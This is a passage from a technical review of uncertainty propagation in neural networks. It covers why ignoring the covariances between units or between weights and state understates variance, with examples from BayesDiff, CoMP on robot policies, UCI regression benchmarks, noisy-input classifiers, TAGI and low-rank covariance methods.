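If a weight and the unit it multiplies both have mean 1 and variance 0.1, and their covariance c is 0.05, their product has mean 1.05 and variance 0.31. Setting c to zero gives 1 and 0.21, which underestimates both. By Stein's identity, a ReLU multiplies each unit's covariance with the weights by the probability that the unit is on, the same rule as for the skip paths of residual layers. With local weights, the cross-covariance is zero and the formulas reduce to those of Wu and colleagues.

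### Why BayesDiff's variance vanishes

Diffusion models for image generation are an important case of repeated weights. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps, using the same network each time to predict the remaining noise. *BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2023) propagates weight uncertainty through these steps to get a variance for every pixel, and uses the sum of these variances to filter out poor images. Its weight posterior is a last-layer Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights of the last layer, with a covariance equal to the inverse curvature of the training objective. Weights that the data determine precisely therefore get small variances.

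Each step of BayesDiff updates the variance of the image from its current variance, the variance of the noise prediction, and the covariance between the image and the prediction. Kou and colleagues estimate this covariance by drawing about ten images from the current Gaussian and running the network on each. Because all of these runs use the trained weights, the estimate reflects how the prediction changes with the image but omits the covariance that arises because the same error in the weights has affected both.

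One line of the derivation mistakenly replaces the average prediction given the current image with the prediction at the trained weights. The two are equal only if the image carries no information about the weights. In the scalar example, x is θ/T after one step, so x determines θ exactly, but the corresponding replacement would still use the mean of θ.

Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, prove that this makes the variance vanish as the steps become finer. They study flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network gives a velocity u and the generator follows it from time 0 to time 1. With T equal Euler steps, each update is x ← x + u(x, t)/T. More steps bring the result closer to the exact path, but the number of steps is only a numerical setting, so the uncertainty about the weights should not depend on it.

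The proof needs two conditions. The velocity must not change faster than L times the change in x, and the total variance of the velocity due to the weights must stay below some limit V. One step can then stretch the existing total variance by at most a factor of (1 + L/T)², and it adds at most V/T². Over all T steps the stretching is at most e^(2L), and there are T additions, so

total variance ≤ T × (V/T²) × e^(2L) = e^(2L)V/T.

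In the scalar example L is 0 and V is s², which makes the bound s²/T, exactly the wrong answer found above.

Keeping the full covariance matrix of x doesn't change the result. The total variance is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the same limits on stretching and additions apply whether or not the method stores the off-diagonal entries.

Some diffusion samplers also add random noise at each step. For these, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues show that the part of the bound due to the weights still falls as 1/T, while the part due to the added noise does not. The total may then look reasonable even though it contains almost no information about the weights.

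BayesDiff's recursion is a sensible approximation for the images its own algorithm generates, because the algorithm draws a fresh noise prediction at every step. Look and colleagues call this using local weights. But a weight posterior is meant to capture how much an image would differ if training had settled on other weights, and the recursion doesn't estimate that.

### Carrying the cross-covariance

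Coherent Moment Propagation, or CoMP, repairs the recursion by carrying a third quantity. Besides the mean and the covariance P of the state, it tracks the state–weight cross-covariance C. The method linearises each step around the mean path. If J_x and J_θ are the derivatives of the velocity with respect to the state and the weights, a small deviation in the state is multiplied by A = I + J_x/T, and a small deviation in the weights by B = J_θ/T. With weight covariance Σ_θ, the updates are

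C → AC + BΣ_θ

P → APAᵀ + ACBᵀ + BCᵀAᵀ + BΣ_θBᵀ,

starting from C = 0 and P = 0. In the scalar example A is 1 and B is 1/T, and the recursion gives the correct variance s².

Applying the updates T times gives P = MΣ_θMᵀ, where M is the sum of the effects of a weight change at every step, each carried forward to the end. M is therefore the Jacobian of the finished sample with respect to the weights, so the recursion applies the previous section's JΣJᵀ formula to the whole generator. Setting C to zero amounts to squaring each step's effect and then adding, rather than squaring the sum, which loses the factor of T.

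Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the total variance of CoMP is at most e^(2L)V, a bound with no 1/T factor. A method that always returned zero variance would also satisfy this bound, so the evidence that CoMP's variance is right has to come from the linearisation and from experiments.

CoMP has two versions. CoMP-EKF computes J_x by automatic differentiation, like an extended Kalman filter. CoMP-UKF estimates A and the transported covariance from sigma points, as in the unscented transform, so it can account for some of the curvature that a tangent approximation leaves out.

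In a toy test, a flow-matching model generated points from a two-dimensional distribution with two peaks. The reference variance came from 4,000 runs with the same starting noise, each using one draw of the last-layer weights. At 100 steps, BayesDiff gave 1/46 of the reference variance, while both versions of CoMP were within 1% of it. Between 10 and 400 steps, BayesDiff's variance halved each time the number of steps doubled, as the theorem predicts, while CoMP's followed the reference.

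### Results on robot policies

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues ran their main experiments on robot policies, networks that turn camera images and other observations into a short sequence of movements. They trained one policy on each of three simulated tasks from the robomimic benchmark: lifting an object, placing a can and fitting a square nut. Each policy generated 16 actions at once in 50 steps. They computed the reference covariance for 150 observations per task, using 6,000 draws of the last-layer weights.

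| Measure | BayesDiff | CoMP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference variance | 6% to 23% | within 0.2% of the reference |
| Error in pairwise differences, relative to the reference Gaussian | 13 to 16 times | within 10% |

All methods used the same weights, posterior and starting noise, so the comparison is a clean test of faithfulness. Adding the full state covariance to BayesDiff helped somewhat, but it still fell well short of the reference.

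BayesDiff's variance errors differ from case to case, so they can mislead even a user who only wants to know which cases are most uncertain. Underestimating every variance by the same factor would preserve that ranking. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues took the ten most and ten least uncertain observations per task according to the reference, and checked whether each method placed them in the same group. BayesDiff placed at most 40% correctly, and which ones it got right changed with the number of steps. Using the full state covariance raised the maximum to 53%. CoMP placed 77% to 93% correctly and kept the observations in nearly the same order from 50 to 400 steps.

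This instability also appeared in a practical task. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues used the uncertainty scores to choose demonstrations for fine-tuning SmolVLA, a robot policy that also takes language instructions, and measured the gain in success rate over choosing at random:

| Steps used for scoring | BayesDiff | CoMP-UKF |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.7 points | +3.5 points |
| 25 | +0.5 points | +3.3 points |
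| 50 | −2.9 points | +3.7 points |

The standard deviations over five policies were between 2 and 4 points, so no single comparison is conclusive, but the steady decline is what we would expect from the theorem. A tester running the policy at its usual 10 steps would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The benefit was less clear for detecting failures while a robot is working. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues flagged a run when its uncertainty exceeded a threshold set on 20 successful runs per task. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5. On nine tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark, CoMP-UKF scored 0.794 and BayesDiff 0.664, both using extra features described below. The best of the other methods, which compared the results of 16 weight draws, scored 0.770 without those features.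 CoMP-EKF scored only 0.679, which Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues attribute to linearisation error.

Faithful propagation probably doesn't fully explain CoMP-UKF's lead. A Monte Carlo estimate using the same posterior and the same number of network evaluations per step, 141 weight draws, reached 0.763. Those draws come from the distribution that CoMP approximates, and 141 of them estimate a variance to within about 12%. On robomimic, the corresponding comparison was a tie at 0.77. Just two separately trained policies did better there than any single-policy method, with accuracies of about 0.83, which suggests that the last-layer posterior limited accuracy more than the propagation did.

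A test with language instructions shows another limit of that posterior. As the instructions became vaguer, the robot failed more often, but the uncertainty estimates from nearly all methods, including CoMP, stayed almost constant. The last layer's inputs had apparently lost the relevant information. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues added the policy's existing image and language features to those inputs and gave the new weights a mean of zero so that the actions stayed the same. Uncertainty then rose with vagueness for every method but one.

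CoMP-UKF took 1.85 seconds per decision for a policy with 70 outputs and 3.38 seconds for one with 350, compared with 0.91 and 0.98 seconds for BayesDiff. These times are more acceptable for choosing training data than for controlling a moving robot.

### Networks fed their own output

A forecasting network that takes its own prediction as the next input has the same problem. Its state and weights may be independent initially, but they become dependent after one step. Adams and Venturi, who also allow the initial state to be uncertain, derive essentially the same updates for C and P as Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues. Their A and B are the network's derivatives with respect to its input and its weights, because the network predicts the next state directly.

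The test used the Lorenz system, a network of about 9,000 weights and a time step of 0.01. Even with the cross-covariance, the single-Gaussian instability described in the previous section began at about time 2, after 200 steps. Small errors in this chaotic system grow a hundredfold by about time 5, so the method failed well before the forecast became useless.

The set of small Gaussians did much better. With 1,000 Gaussians and a random draw from each every 20 steps, the means and variances closely followed those of 3,000 Monte Carlo runs for 500 steps. Using 100 Gaussians worked about as well, as did any interval between draws from 10 to 50 steps.

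Each draw also resets the cross-covariance to zero, which explains why frequent draws make the uncertainty too small. In the scalar example, resetting C every k steps gives a final variance of s²k/T. Resetting at every step brings back the full collapse to s²/T, and resetting every 20 steps over 500 steps leaves only 4% of the variance. The Lorenz results were much better, but that test also included uncertainty in the initial state, which the set of Gaussians carries forward without this loss. The good match is therefore weaker evidence about the weights' share of the variance. Keeping the dependence would require adjusting each Gaussian's mean weights to fit the point drawn from it.

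Memory is the other difficulty, since C has one entry for every pair of a state variable and a weight. Adams and Venturi also modelled the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in space and time, with 200 state variables and about 300,000 weights. The cross-covariances alone took up 48 gigabytes for a hundred Gaussians, and a forecast of 500 steps took 13 hours, compared with two minutes for the Lorenz system. The method tracked the mean and the early growth of the variance. When Adams and Venturi dropped the cross-covariance to save memory, the variance was substantially too small. CoMP avoids most of this storage and computation by treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

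## What experiments show about the cost of ignoring correlations

The measured effect of diagonal propagation varies widely between experiments. In regression benchmarks for Bayesian networks, dropping the covariances barely changed the test likelihood. In small classifiers with noisy inputs, it made the output standard deviations 27 to 47 times too small. Most of this difference comes from whether the weights or the inputs were random, and some comes from the use of measures that can't detect a wrong variance.

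### Regression benchmarks for Bayesian networks

Wu and colleagues compared full and diagonal versions of their training method on nine datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. Each network had one hidden layer and predicted a number, such as the strength of a concrete mix, together with its noise variance. They trained on 90% of the cases, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

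Wright and colleagues later ran the same benchmark with their own code. They kept the full covariance throughout and compared two ways of computing it, the older approximation by Wu and colleagues and their own series. The average test log-likelihoods, in nats per test case (higher is better), were:

| Dataset | Wu and colleagues, full | Wu and colleagues, diagonal | Wright and colleagues, full, older formula | Wright and colleagues, full, series |
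|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.41 | −2.42 | −2.33 | −2.31 |
| Concrete strength | −3.06 | −3.07 | −2.99 | −2.98 |
| Energy efficiency | −1.01 | −1.06 | −1.30 | −1.27 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Naval propulsion | 6.29 | 6.22 | 5.73 | 5.81 |
| Power plant | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.82 | −2.82 |
| Protein structure | −2.85 | −2.84 | −2.97 | −2.97 |
| Wine quality | −0.90 | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.91 |
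| Yacht resistance | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.25 |

The diagonal version, which ignores correlations between units, scored 0.016 nats worse on average and 0.07 nats worse at most. On the protein data it scored slightly better. Wu and colleagues call it surprising that this version kept so much of the performance.

This result is less surprising given the network's structure. With a fixed input, one hidden layer and independent weights, full and diagonal propagation give the same output variances because the covariances between hidden units are zero. The two methods can differ only in the covariance between the two outputs (the predicted value and the log of its noise variance), which share the same hidden units. That covariance appears in the training objective but not in the formula for the predictive variance. The benchmark therefore measured the covariance's effect on training, plus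 chance differences between training runs. This is a deduction from the formulas, with no further assumptions.

The results of Wright and colleagues suggest how large chance differences can be. Their networks had the same design, so both covariance formulas should return zero for every pair of hidden units. The likelihoods still differed by up to 0.08 nats, which is more than the largest loss from using the diagonal version. The two programs may have computed the variances differently, or the training runs may have ended with different weights. On the naval data, where the gap was largest, the standard deviation over the 20 splits was about 0.2.

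Wright and colleagues suggest that better covariances may have helped so little because the older approximation was already accurate enough, because other parts of the learning problem matter more, or because the assumption of independent weights limits the benefit. In a network with one hidden layer, the independence assumption alone is enough to explain the small benefit.

Details of the training code mattered far more than the covariances. On the naval data, training by sampling was 0.35 nats worse than full-covariance training in the original experiment, but 0.11 nats better than the series in the repeat. Wright and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to different hyperparameters.

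Observation noise can also hide errors in the model variance. If the noise makes up 85% of the total variance on some dataset, a method could estimate the model variance as zero and change the log-likelihood by less than 0.01 nats, the smallest difference the table shows. A deeper network, in which the covariances matter, could therefore score well on the same benchmark with a badly wrong model variance.

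### Noisy inputs in small classifiers

Petersen and colleagues tested the opposite situation, with fixed weights and uncertain inputs. Their networks classified Iris flowers into three species from four measurements, and each hidden layer had 100 units. They added Gaussian noise to the measurements and used a million random runs as the reference. The results are averages over ten networks with ten inputs each.

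At an input standard deviation of 0.1, the overlap with the true distribution of the three output scores was:

| Hidden ReLU layers | Moment matching, full | Moment matching, diagonal | Linearisation, full | Linearisation, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.23 |

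Moment matching and linearisation handle the ReLU very differently, but both lost about the same amount without covariances. The missing covariances therefore probably caused the loss, rather than how each method handles the activation function.

Ignoring correlations halved the overlap in the Iris networks, even with a single hidden layer. The Bayesian regression networks were just as shallow but lost almost nothing. The hidden units in the Iris networks vary together because noise in the four inputs reaches all 100 of them, whereas each hidden unit in the regression networks has its own random weights.

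Overlap also depends on the correlations between the three output scores, which a diagonal method can't represent even if its variances are right. The standard deviations of the individual scores don't depend on these correlations. In the networks with four ReLU layers, full moment matching gave 99% of the true standard deviation, and diagonal moment matching gave between 2.1% and 3.7%. Even with the right means, a nominal 95% interval from the diagonal method would contain the noisy score only 3% to 6% of the time, and the excess NLL would be between about 360 and 1,100 nats.

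These ratios don't fit well with the overlaps in the table. A Gaussian with 2.5% of the true standard deviation overlaps with the true one by only about 6%, and the overlap for all three scores together can't exceed the overlap for any one of them. The reported overlap of 0.26 is about four times as high. Petersen and colleagues computed overlaps by sorting the outputs into a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, and a very narrow distribution can fall in the same box as much of a far wider one. They report that finer grids gave very similar results. Still, the standard deviations suggest that the diagonal methods did worse than their overlaps imply, and that these overlaps stop falling after four layers partly because of the grid.

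With four ReLU layers and an input standard deviation of 0.1, the Wasserstein distance was also smaller for full moment matching (0.13) than for the diagonal version (2.14).

Increasing the input noise narrowed the gap but did not close it. At an input standard deviation of 1,000, where moment matching is itself inaccurate, the full version gave 34% to 38% of the true standard deviation and the diagonal version gave 1.8% to 3.0%.

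Networks with leaky ReLU, GELU or SiLU (another smooth relative of ReLU) gave almost the same results. With four hidden layers, linearisation had an overlap of 0.97 when it included covariances and 0.23 to 0.25 when it ignored them. Ignoring covariances reduced the overlap much less in networks with logistic sigmoids, from 0.99 to 0.78, though the reason isn't clear.

Kuang and Lin saw the same kind of error when they tested a diagonal method, among others, on 36 random networks. In many cases the method's output distribution was too narrow, as their copying example predicts. One clear case was a wide sine network with trained weights and a small input variance, so the failure doesn't require random weights or large noise.

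### A larger image classifier

The ResNet-18 test of Petersen and colleagues contains a clean comparison, because they ran linearisation both with and without covariances on the same network. The total variation errors in the predicted class probabilities were:

| Noise standard deviation | Full | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.0031 |
| 0.02 | 0.0032 | 0.0089 |
| 0.05 | 0.0114 | 0.0216 |
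| 0.1 | 0.0367 | 0.0490 |

Dropping the covariances quadrupled the error at the lowest noise level and increased it by a third at the highest. These errors are all small compared with those on Iris.

The measure is probably part of the reason. If the noise is too weak to change an image's predicted class, even a method that reports no uncertainty gets that image right. At the lowest noise level, the standard deviation of the diagonal error across images was nine times its mean, so a few images near a class boundary must account for most of the error. An image also has 3,072 independent sources of pixel noise, compared with four for an Iris flower, which should weaken the correlations between units. The test doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

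### When the noise level is adjustable

In the noisy-input experiments so far, the noise level was given. If the user can choose it, a larger assumed noise can make up for variance lost in propagation.

Petersen and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images of handwritten digits to make the networks robust. They then attacked the networks by changing each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range. The best networks trained with full covariances classified 85% of the images correctly, compared with 14% for ordinarily trained networks. Networks trained without covariances became robust to the attack only when the assumed input noise was fairly large. This fits the earlier finding that diagonal training needs more input noise in deeper networks.

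Their interval tests on eight UCI datasets are harder to interpret. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units received noisy inputs, and linearisation with full covariances gave a 95% interval for each prediction. These intervals contained 91% to 95% of the test values across the datasets, while intervals from 1,000 noisy runs contained 94% or 95%. The two kinds of interval had similar widths on most datasets, for example 0.25 and 0.26 on the concrete data.

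It worked better to add the propagated variance to the noise variance predicted by a second kind of network, which is trained to output both a mean and a variance. Intervals based on the combined variance contained 94% or 95% of the test values on every dataset. They were narrower than those from the second network alone on seven of the eight datasets and equally wide on the other.

These results show that propagated input noise can give useful intervals, but they don't show that the covariances are necessary. Petersen and colleagues searched for the best input variance on each dataset and reported only networks whose intervals contained between 92.5% and 97.5% of the validation cases. This search can correct a variance that is wrong by any constant factor. With a diagonal version, it would probably have selected a larger input variance and given similar coverage, though they didn't include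 one in this test.

Another of their experiments did include a diagonal method. A digit classifier received equal numbers of digit and letter images and had to decline the letters. The score combines the error rates at every possible cut-off, and a perfect classifier would get 12.5%. The best networks trained with diagonal moment matching and full linearisation scored 19.0% and 18.3% respectively, a difference within the variation between runs. The two networks also had different training losses and noise levels. The result shows that a diagonal method can compete on a practical task after tuning, but not that its variances were right.

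### Learning weights without covariances

TAGI (tractable approximate Gaussian inference), the method of Goulet and colleagues, is a useful case because it needs propagated moments for learning as well as for prediction. It treats the weights and the output as jointly Gaussian. A forward pass computes the mean and variance of the output Y and its covariance with each weight w. When the observed value y arrives, the standard formulas for conditioning a Gaussian update the weight directly:

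new mean of w = E[w] + Cov(w, Y)/Var(Y) × (y − E[Y])

new variance of w = Var(w) − Cov(w, Y)²/Var(Y).

Suppose a weight has mean 1 and variance 0.1, the output has variance 0.5, and their covariance is 0.05. If the observation is 1 above the prediction, the update raises the weight's mean to 1.1 and lowers its variance to 0.095 without gradient descent. TAGI works backwards from the output, updating each layer's hidden units before the weights that feed them. It drops all covariances between weights and between units in the same layer, so the computation is proportional to the number of weights.

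With these simplifications, TAGI performed about as well on the UCI benchmarks as probabilistic backpropagation, an earlier method for Bayesian networks. TAGI's test log-likelihood was higher on four datasets, lower on four and equal on one. But probabilistic backpropagation also propagates only variances, as Wu and colleagues point out, so this comparison can't show what the covariances would have added.

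More direct evidence comes from a small problem with 20 noisy observations of x³, on which Goulet and colleagues ran TAGI with full covariance matrices for the weights and hidden units. Strong positive and negative correlations were common with five units per layer, but most correlations were close to zero with 50. This supports their argument that covariances can be left out in wide layers.

A sum of n independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1, illustrates the trend. Observing the sum exactly makes the individual values negatively correlated, because if one is higher, the others must add up to less. The correlation between any two is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten values and −0.01 for a hundred.

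The same example shows why ignoring small correlations can cause large errors. After the observation, we know the sum exactly, so its variance is zero. But each of the hundred values still has a variance of 0.99, and a diagonal calculation adds these up to 99. The sum's variance was 100 before the observation, so the diagonal calculation implies that we learned almost nothing about the sum by observing it.

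TAGI still learns, probably in part because it goes through the data many times, starting each pass from the result of the previous one. In the example, every further pass would reduce the diagonal variance by another 1%, to 67 after 40 passes. Goulet and colleagues used 40 passes on the benchmarks. On the x³ problem, they used 31 because that gave the best likelihood on validation data. Repeated passes count the same evidence more than once, which would be a mistake in exact Bayesian inference. Here the number of passes controls how quickly the uncertainty shrinks, and tuning it on validation data can offset other errors.

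No such setting helped in the input-noise test described earlier. The weights in that test were effectively certain, and only the full version of TAGI gave the right output standard deviation. Goulet and colleagues therefore recommend full covariances for the hidden units when input uncertainty is critical, for example in reinforcement learning when an agent observes only part of its environment. Full covariances require more computation, however, and TAGI's main attraction is that it needs little.

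Correlations between weights are a separate issue from correlations between units, although papers use the word "diagonal" for both. Goulet and colleagues cite David MacKay's 1992 finding that ignoring correlations between weights worked badly in networks with 5 to 20 hidden units. They also cite a 2020 study by Farquhar and colleagues, which found that it made no significant difference in deep networks. The 2020 result doesn't justify dropping the covariances between units, because units become correlated from the second hidden layer on even when the weights are treated as independent.

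### Models that run through time

Models of changing systems carry uncertainty through many time steps as well as many layers. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Neural SDEs* (Look, Peters and Kandemir, 2020) studies stochastic differential equations in which one neural network gives the direction of change and another gives the strength of the random disturbances. Its method propagates the full covariance matrix through the layers at each step and from one step to the next. This took as much computation as simulating 12 trajectories, while sampling needed at least 64 to be about as well calibrated.

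This comparison is with sampling, so it doesn't measure what a diagonal version would lose. A simple calculation suggests that the loss can be severe. In suitable units, the position and velocity of a mass on a frictionless spring exchange magnitudes every quarter of a cycle. If the position starts with variance 4 and the velocity with variance 1, the variances should be 1 and 4 a quarter of a cycle later.

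In the full calculation, each small step creates a covariance between position and velocity, which changes both variances. A diagonal calculation deletes this covariance after every step, leaving only terms proportional to the square of the step size. These terms vanish as the steps become smaller, so the diagonal variances stay at 4 and 1. The diagonal method is overconfident about the velocity and underconfident about the position, so no single scale factor can correct both errors.

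### Why the results diverge

These are the main direct comparisons between full and diagonal propagation:

| Network | What is random | Hidden layers | Measure | Full | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression | Weights | 1 | Mean test log-likelihood, nine datasets | −0.676 | −0.691 |
| Iris classifier | Inputs | 1 | Overlap with true distribution | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Iris classifier | Inputs | 4 | Output standard deviation relative to truth | 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
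| ResNet-18 | Inputs | Many | Error in class probabilities, noise 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.0031 |
| TAGI on x³ | Inputs | 1 and 2 | Output standard deviation | Close to correct | Wrong |

The first two networks have the same depth but opposite results. They also differ in data, training and measures, so the experiments alone don't prove that the source of randomness caused the difference. But the covariance formula predicts this pattern. TAGI's results also support this explanation, since the diagonal version learned uncertain weights reasonably well but failed with uncertain inputs. The earlier results of Shekhovtsov and colleagues show a similar contrast between input noise and fresh dropout noise inside one network.

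None of the comparisons in the table covers a Bayesian network with two or more hidden layers, where the covariances between hidden units begin to matter. We can therefore only infer from the arithmetic and the experiments with noisy inputs how much ignoring these covariances harms a typical deep Bayesian network. Uncertainty in the later weights should reduce the harm, because it weakens the correlations.

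### How training can hide a wrong variance

Even a direct comparison on a deep network could mislead if each version were trained separately. Kuang and Lin make this argument against the usual way of testing propagation methods. In their toy case, described earlier, training adapted the model's only parameter to a wrong variance formula, and the predictions were perfectly calibrated. They also quote Frey and Hinton's 1999 observation that learning can improve a bound on the likelihood even when the program computes the distribution of the hidden units incorrectly.

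The same thing can happen with missing covariances. Suppose a network averages 100 correlated units, so the diagonal calculation gives 1/43 of the true variance on typical inputs. If training can freely scale the uncertainty in the weights, it can make the variance about 43 times larger, so that the stated uncertainty matches the errors in the data. The test likelihood on similar data will then look fine.

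The correction fails for any input on which the units are less correlated. If the units are independent for an input, the diagonal calculation omits nothing, so the inflated weight uncertainty makes the stated variance 43 times too large. As in the toy case, correcting the calculation without retraining would also spoil the calibration. Monte Carlo sampling includes the correlations, so switching to it would make the intervals on typical inputs about 6.6 times too wide.

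This argument shows that compensation is possible, but compensation may not explain a particular benchmark result. The regression networks of Wu and colleagues, for example, had no error in the hidden covariances to compensate for. Compensation better explains the robustness experiment, where training without covariances required a larger assumed noise.

### Tests on a frozen network

Kuang and Lin avoid the problem by using the frozen Bayesian networks described earlier, which were trained without any propagation method. The networks had one hidden layer of GELU units, and the test covered eleven UCI datasets.

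Predictions on the concrete data and a Parkinson's disease dataset improved with more terms in the series. The accuracy of the propagation formula can therefore make a measurable difference that the likelihood benchmark of Wright and colleagues didn't show.

The result may not concern correlations, though. If the posterior treats the weights as independent, as is usual, the covariances between hidden units in such a network are all zero, however many terms the series has. Extra terms can still change the variances if the program computes those with the series too. For a GELU unit whose pre-activation has mean 0 and variance 1, one term gives 72% of the correct variance and two terms give 98%. The improvement may therefore come entirely from better variances, which a diagonal method could also compute.

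The comparison also had no diagonal version. A test that measures the effect of ignoring correlations in a Bayesian network would need one, along with at least two hidden layers. It should also include inputs far from the training data, where the model variance makes up more of the total variance.

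## Keeping the cost down in large networks

Most of the networks in the previous section are small enough to store a covariance matrix for every layer. In a large image or language model, a single layer's matrix can exceed the memory of a GPU, so practical methods keep only some of the covariances, or none.

### Memory and time

A covariance matrix for d units has d² entries, so doubling a layer's width quadruples the memory and makes the matrix products take eight times as long. Wu and colleagues timed single layers on a V100, a data-centre GPU. Full covariances took as long as about 300 Monte Carlo runs, while the diagonal version took as long as one. The largest layers filled the GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory. Postels and colleagues got a similar ratio in networks with only 50 or 100 hidden units. Their full-covariance calculation took 0.06 seconds and 10,000 dropout runs took 3 to 5 seconds,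 so the calculation took as long as roughly 100 to 200 runs.

Transformers make the problem worse because each of their layers holds many tokens. ViT-Base, a widely used image classifier, cuts an image into 196 patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a vector of 768 numbers. For one image, at four bytes per number, a layer needs this much memory:

| What the layer stores | Numbers | Memory |
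|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 150,528 | 0.6 MB |
| Means and variances | 301,056 | 1.2 MB |
| Covariances within each token | 116 million | 0.46 GB |
| Covariances between all units | 22.7 billion | 91 GB |

The feed-forward part of the network temporarily widens each token to 3,072 numbers, which raises the last figure to about 1.5 terabytes. Wieczorek and colleagues estimate the increase over an ordinary run at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so they propagate only variances.

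### A diagonal plus a few shared patterns

Ignoring correlations does the most harm when many units share the same variation, and shared variation can take little memory to store. The earlier example averaged 100 ReLU units, each with variance 0.341 and with covariance 0.145 between every pair. Their covariance matrix is 0.145 everywhere, plus another 0.196 on the diagonal. The constant part is a column of 100 equal numbers (each 0.381) multiplied by its own transpose. We can therefore store the column and the diagonal additions, which is 200 numbers instead of 10,000, and still get the correct variance of the average, 0.147, whereas the diagonal estimate was 0.0034.

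Ahle, Karimi and Tang, in *Favour*, approximate every covariance matrix in this way, as

Σ ≈ Λ + UUᵀ,

where Λ is diagonal and U has r columns, usually two to four. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance matrix. Each column of U describes a pattern in which the units move together. With four columns, a layer of ViT-Base would need 3.6 megabytes.

The number of columns a layer needs depends on the source of the randomness. If four measurements are uncertain and the weights are fixed, the first layer's pre-activations need exactly four columns, however wide the layer is. Independent weights and dropout add variance only to the diagonal of the covariance in the layer where they act, so Λ represents that variance exactly. The next layer then mixes it across units, which creates new correlations.

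That mixing is the difficult step. After a linear layer the covariance matrix is M = W(Λ + UUᵀ)Wᵀ. The part with U is easy, since WU still has r columns. But WΛWᵀ is usually a full matrix, and computing it takes on the order of d³ operations. Favour approximates M without ever computing it:

1. Start with a matrix V of r random columns.
2. Set the new diagonal to the diagonal of M minus that of the current low-rank part, and replace any negative entries with zero.
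3. Multiply V by M minus the new diagonal, and make the resulting columns orthogonal. This turns them towards the directions with the most shared variance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 two to four times, then set the diagonal once more.

Multiplying M by a column only requires multiplying the column by Wᵀ, then by Λ + UUᵀ, then by W. Three repetitions with two columns therefore take about a dozen multiplications by W or its transpose. To save more time, Ahle and colleagues replace W in these steps with a low-rank approximation whose rank is at most a tenth of the layer's width. The algorithm sets the diagonal last, so the approximation leaves the layer's variances correct and affects only the covariances, unless a diagonal entry had to be replaced with zero.

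For activation functions, Favour can rescale each unit by the ratio of its standard deviations after and before the function. This preserves the spiked form but leaves every correlation unchanged, whereas ReLU changes them. For two units with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5 before ReLU, rescaling gives a covariance of 0.170 instead of the correct 0.145. With correlation −0.5, it gives −0.170 instead of −0.105. The first term of Wright and colleagues' series would also preserve the form, since it only multiplies each unit's row of U by the probability that the unit is on. It gives covariances of 0.125 and −0.125, both closer to the correct values.

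Ahle and colleagues report that Favour takes as long as two or three Monte Carlo runs and matches the quality of 10 to 100 runs. They tested it on small regression networks and on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with randomness only in LeNet's last two dense layers. With enough runs, sampling gave better results than Favour on all three image datasets. The plots show only the best trade-offs between time and quality across many Favour settings, so they don't isolate the low-rank part's contribution.

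Favour did less well in another of their tests. They trained LeNet on handwritten digits and checked whether its uncertainty could separate digits from pictures of clothing. Guessing would score 50% and perfect separation 100%. Across four versions of the network, Favour scored 77% to 89%. Sampling with a similar amount of computation scored 79% to 91% and did better on three of the four.

### Full covariances in some layers only

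Postels and colleagues use full covariance matrices for dense layers and only variances for convolutions, where distant outputs are nearly uncorrelated. They illustrate this with a small CIFAR-10 network that repeats dropout, convolution and ReLU layers, each with only 300 units. Large regions of the plotted covariance matrices are close to zero, and every dropout layer strengthens the diagonal.

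The approximation was poor in Bayesian SegNet, a larger network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The tested version had dropout in its central blocks, far from the output. The average difference between the propagated and sampled variances was 93.7% of the average sampled variance. If the propagated variances were too small everywhere, their average was about one-sixteenth of the sampled average.

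Even so, both methods produced similar uncertainty maps, with the most uncertainty at the edges of objects. When Postels and colleagues sorted pixels by uncertainty, the error rate rose with uncertainty in much the same way for both methods. They conclude that the missing covariances act mainly as a "variance bias". Sorting can't reveal an error that affects all pixels equally, so this result supports using the diagonal method to rank pixels, but not trusting the size of its variances.

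The mismatch largely disappears if the randomness enters late in the network. Postels and colleagues also tested a network that estimates depth from a single photograph, with dropout only before the last convolution. The dropout noise is independent and passes through only one linear layer, so there are no covariances to ignore. The gap between the propagated and sampled variances shrank as the number of runs grew. Postels and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the sigmoid at the output.

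A similar shortcut works for uncertain weights. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, its inputs h are fixed numbers, and the covariance between outputs k and l is hᵀCov(Wₖ, Wₗ)h, where Wₖ and Wₗ are the weights leading to each output. The covariance matrix then has only one row and one column per output. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* reports that prediction in this case takes 3.8 milliseconds per image with ViT-Base, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary prediction.

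The drawback of this saving is that the method ignores uncertainty in all earlier weights. On CIFAR-100, the last-layer version had an NLL of 0.541, compared with 0.426 for a version with uncertain attention weights in the last two blocks. Part of this gap comes from training, because only the layers treated as uncertain were fine-tuned in each version. Accuracy was 85.3% for the last-layer version and 87.9% for the other.

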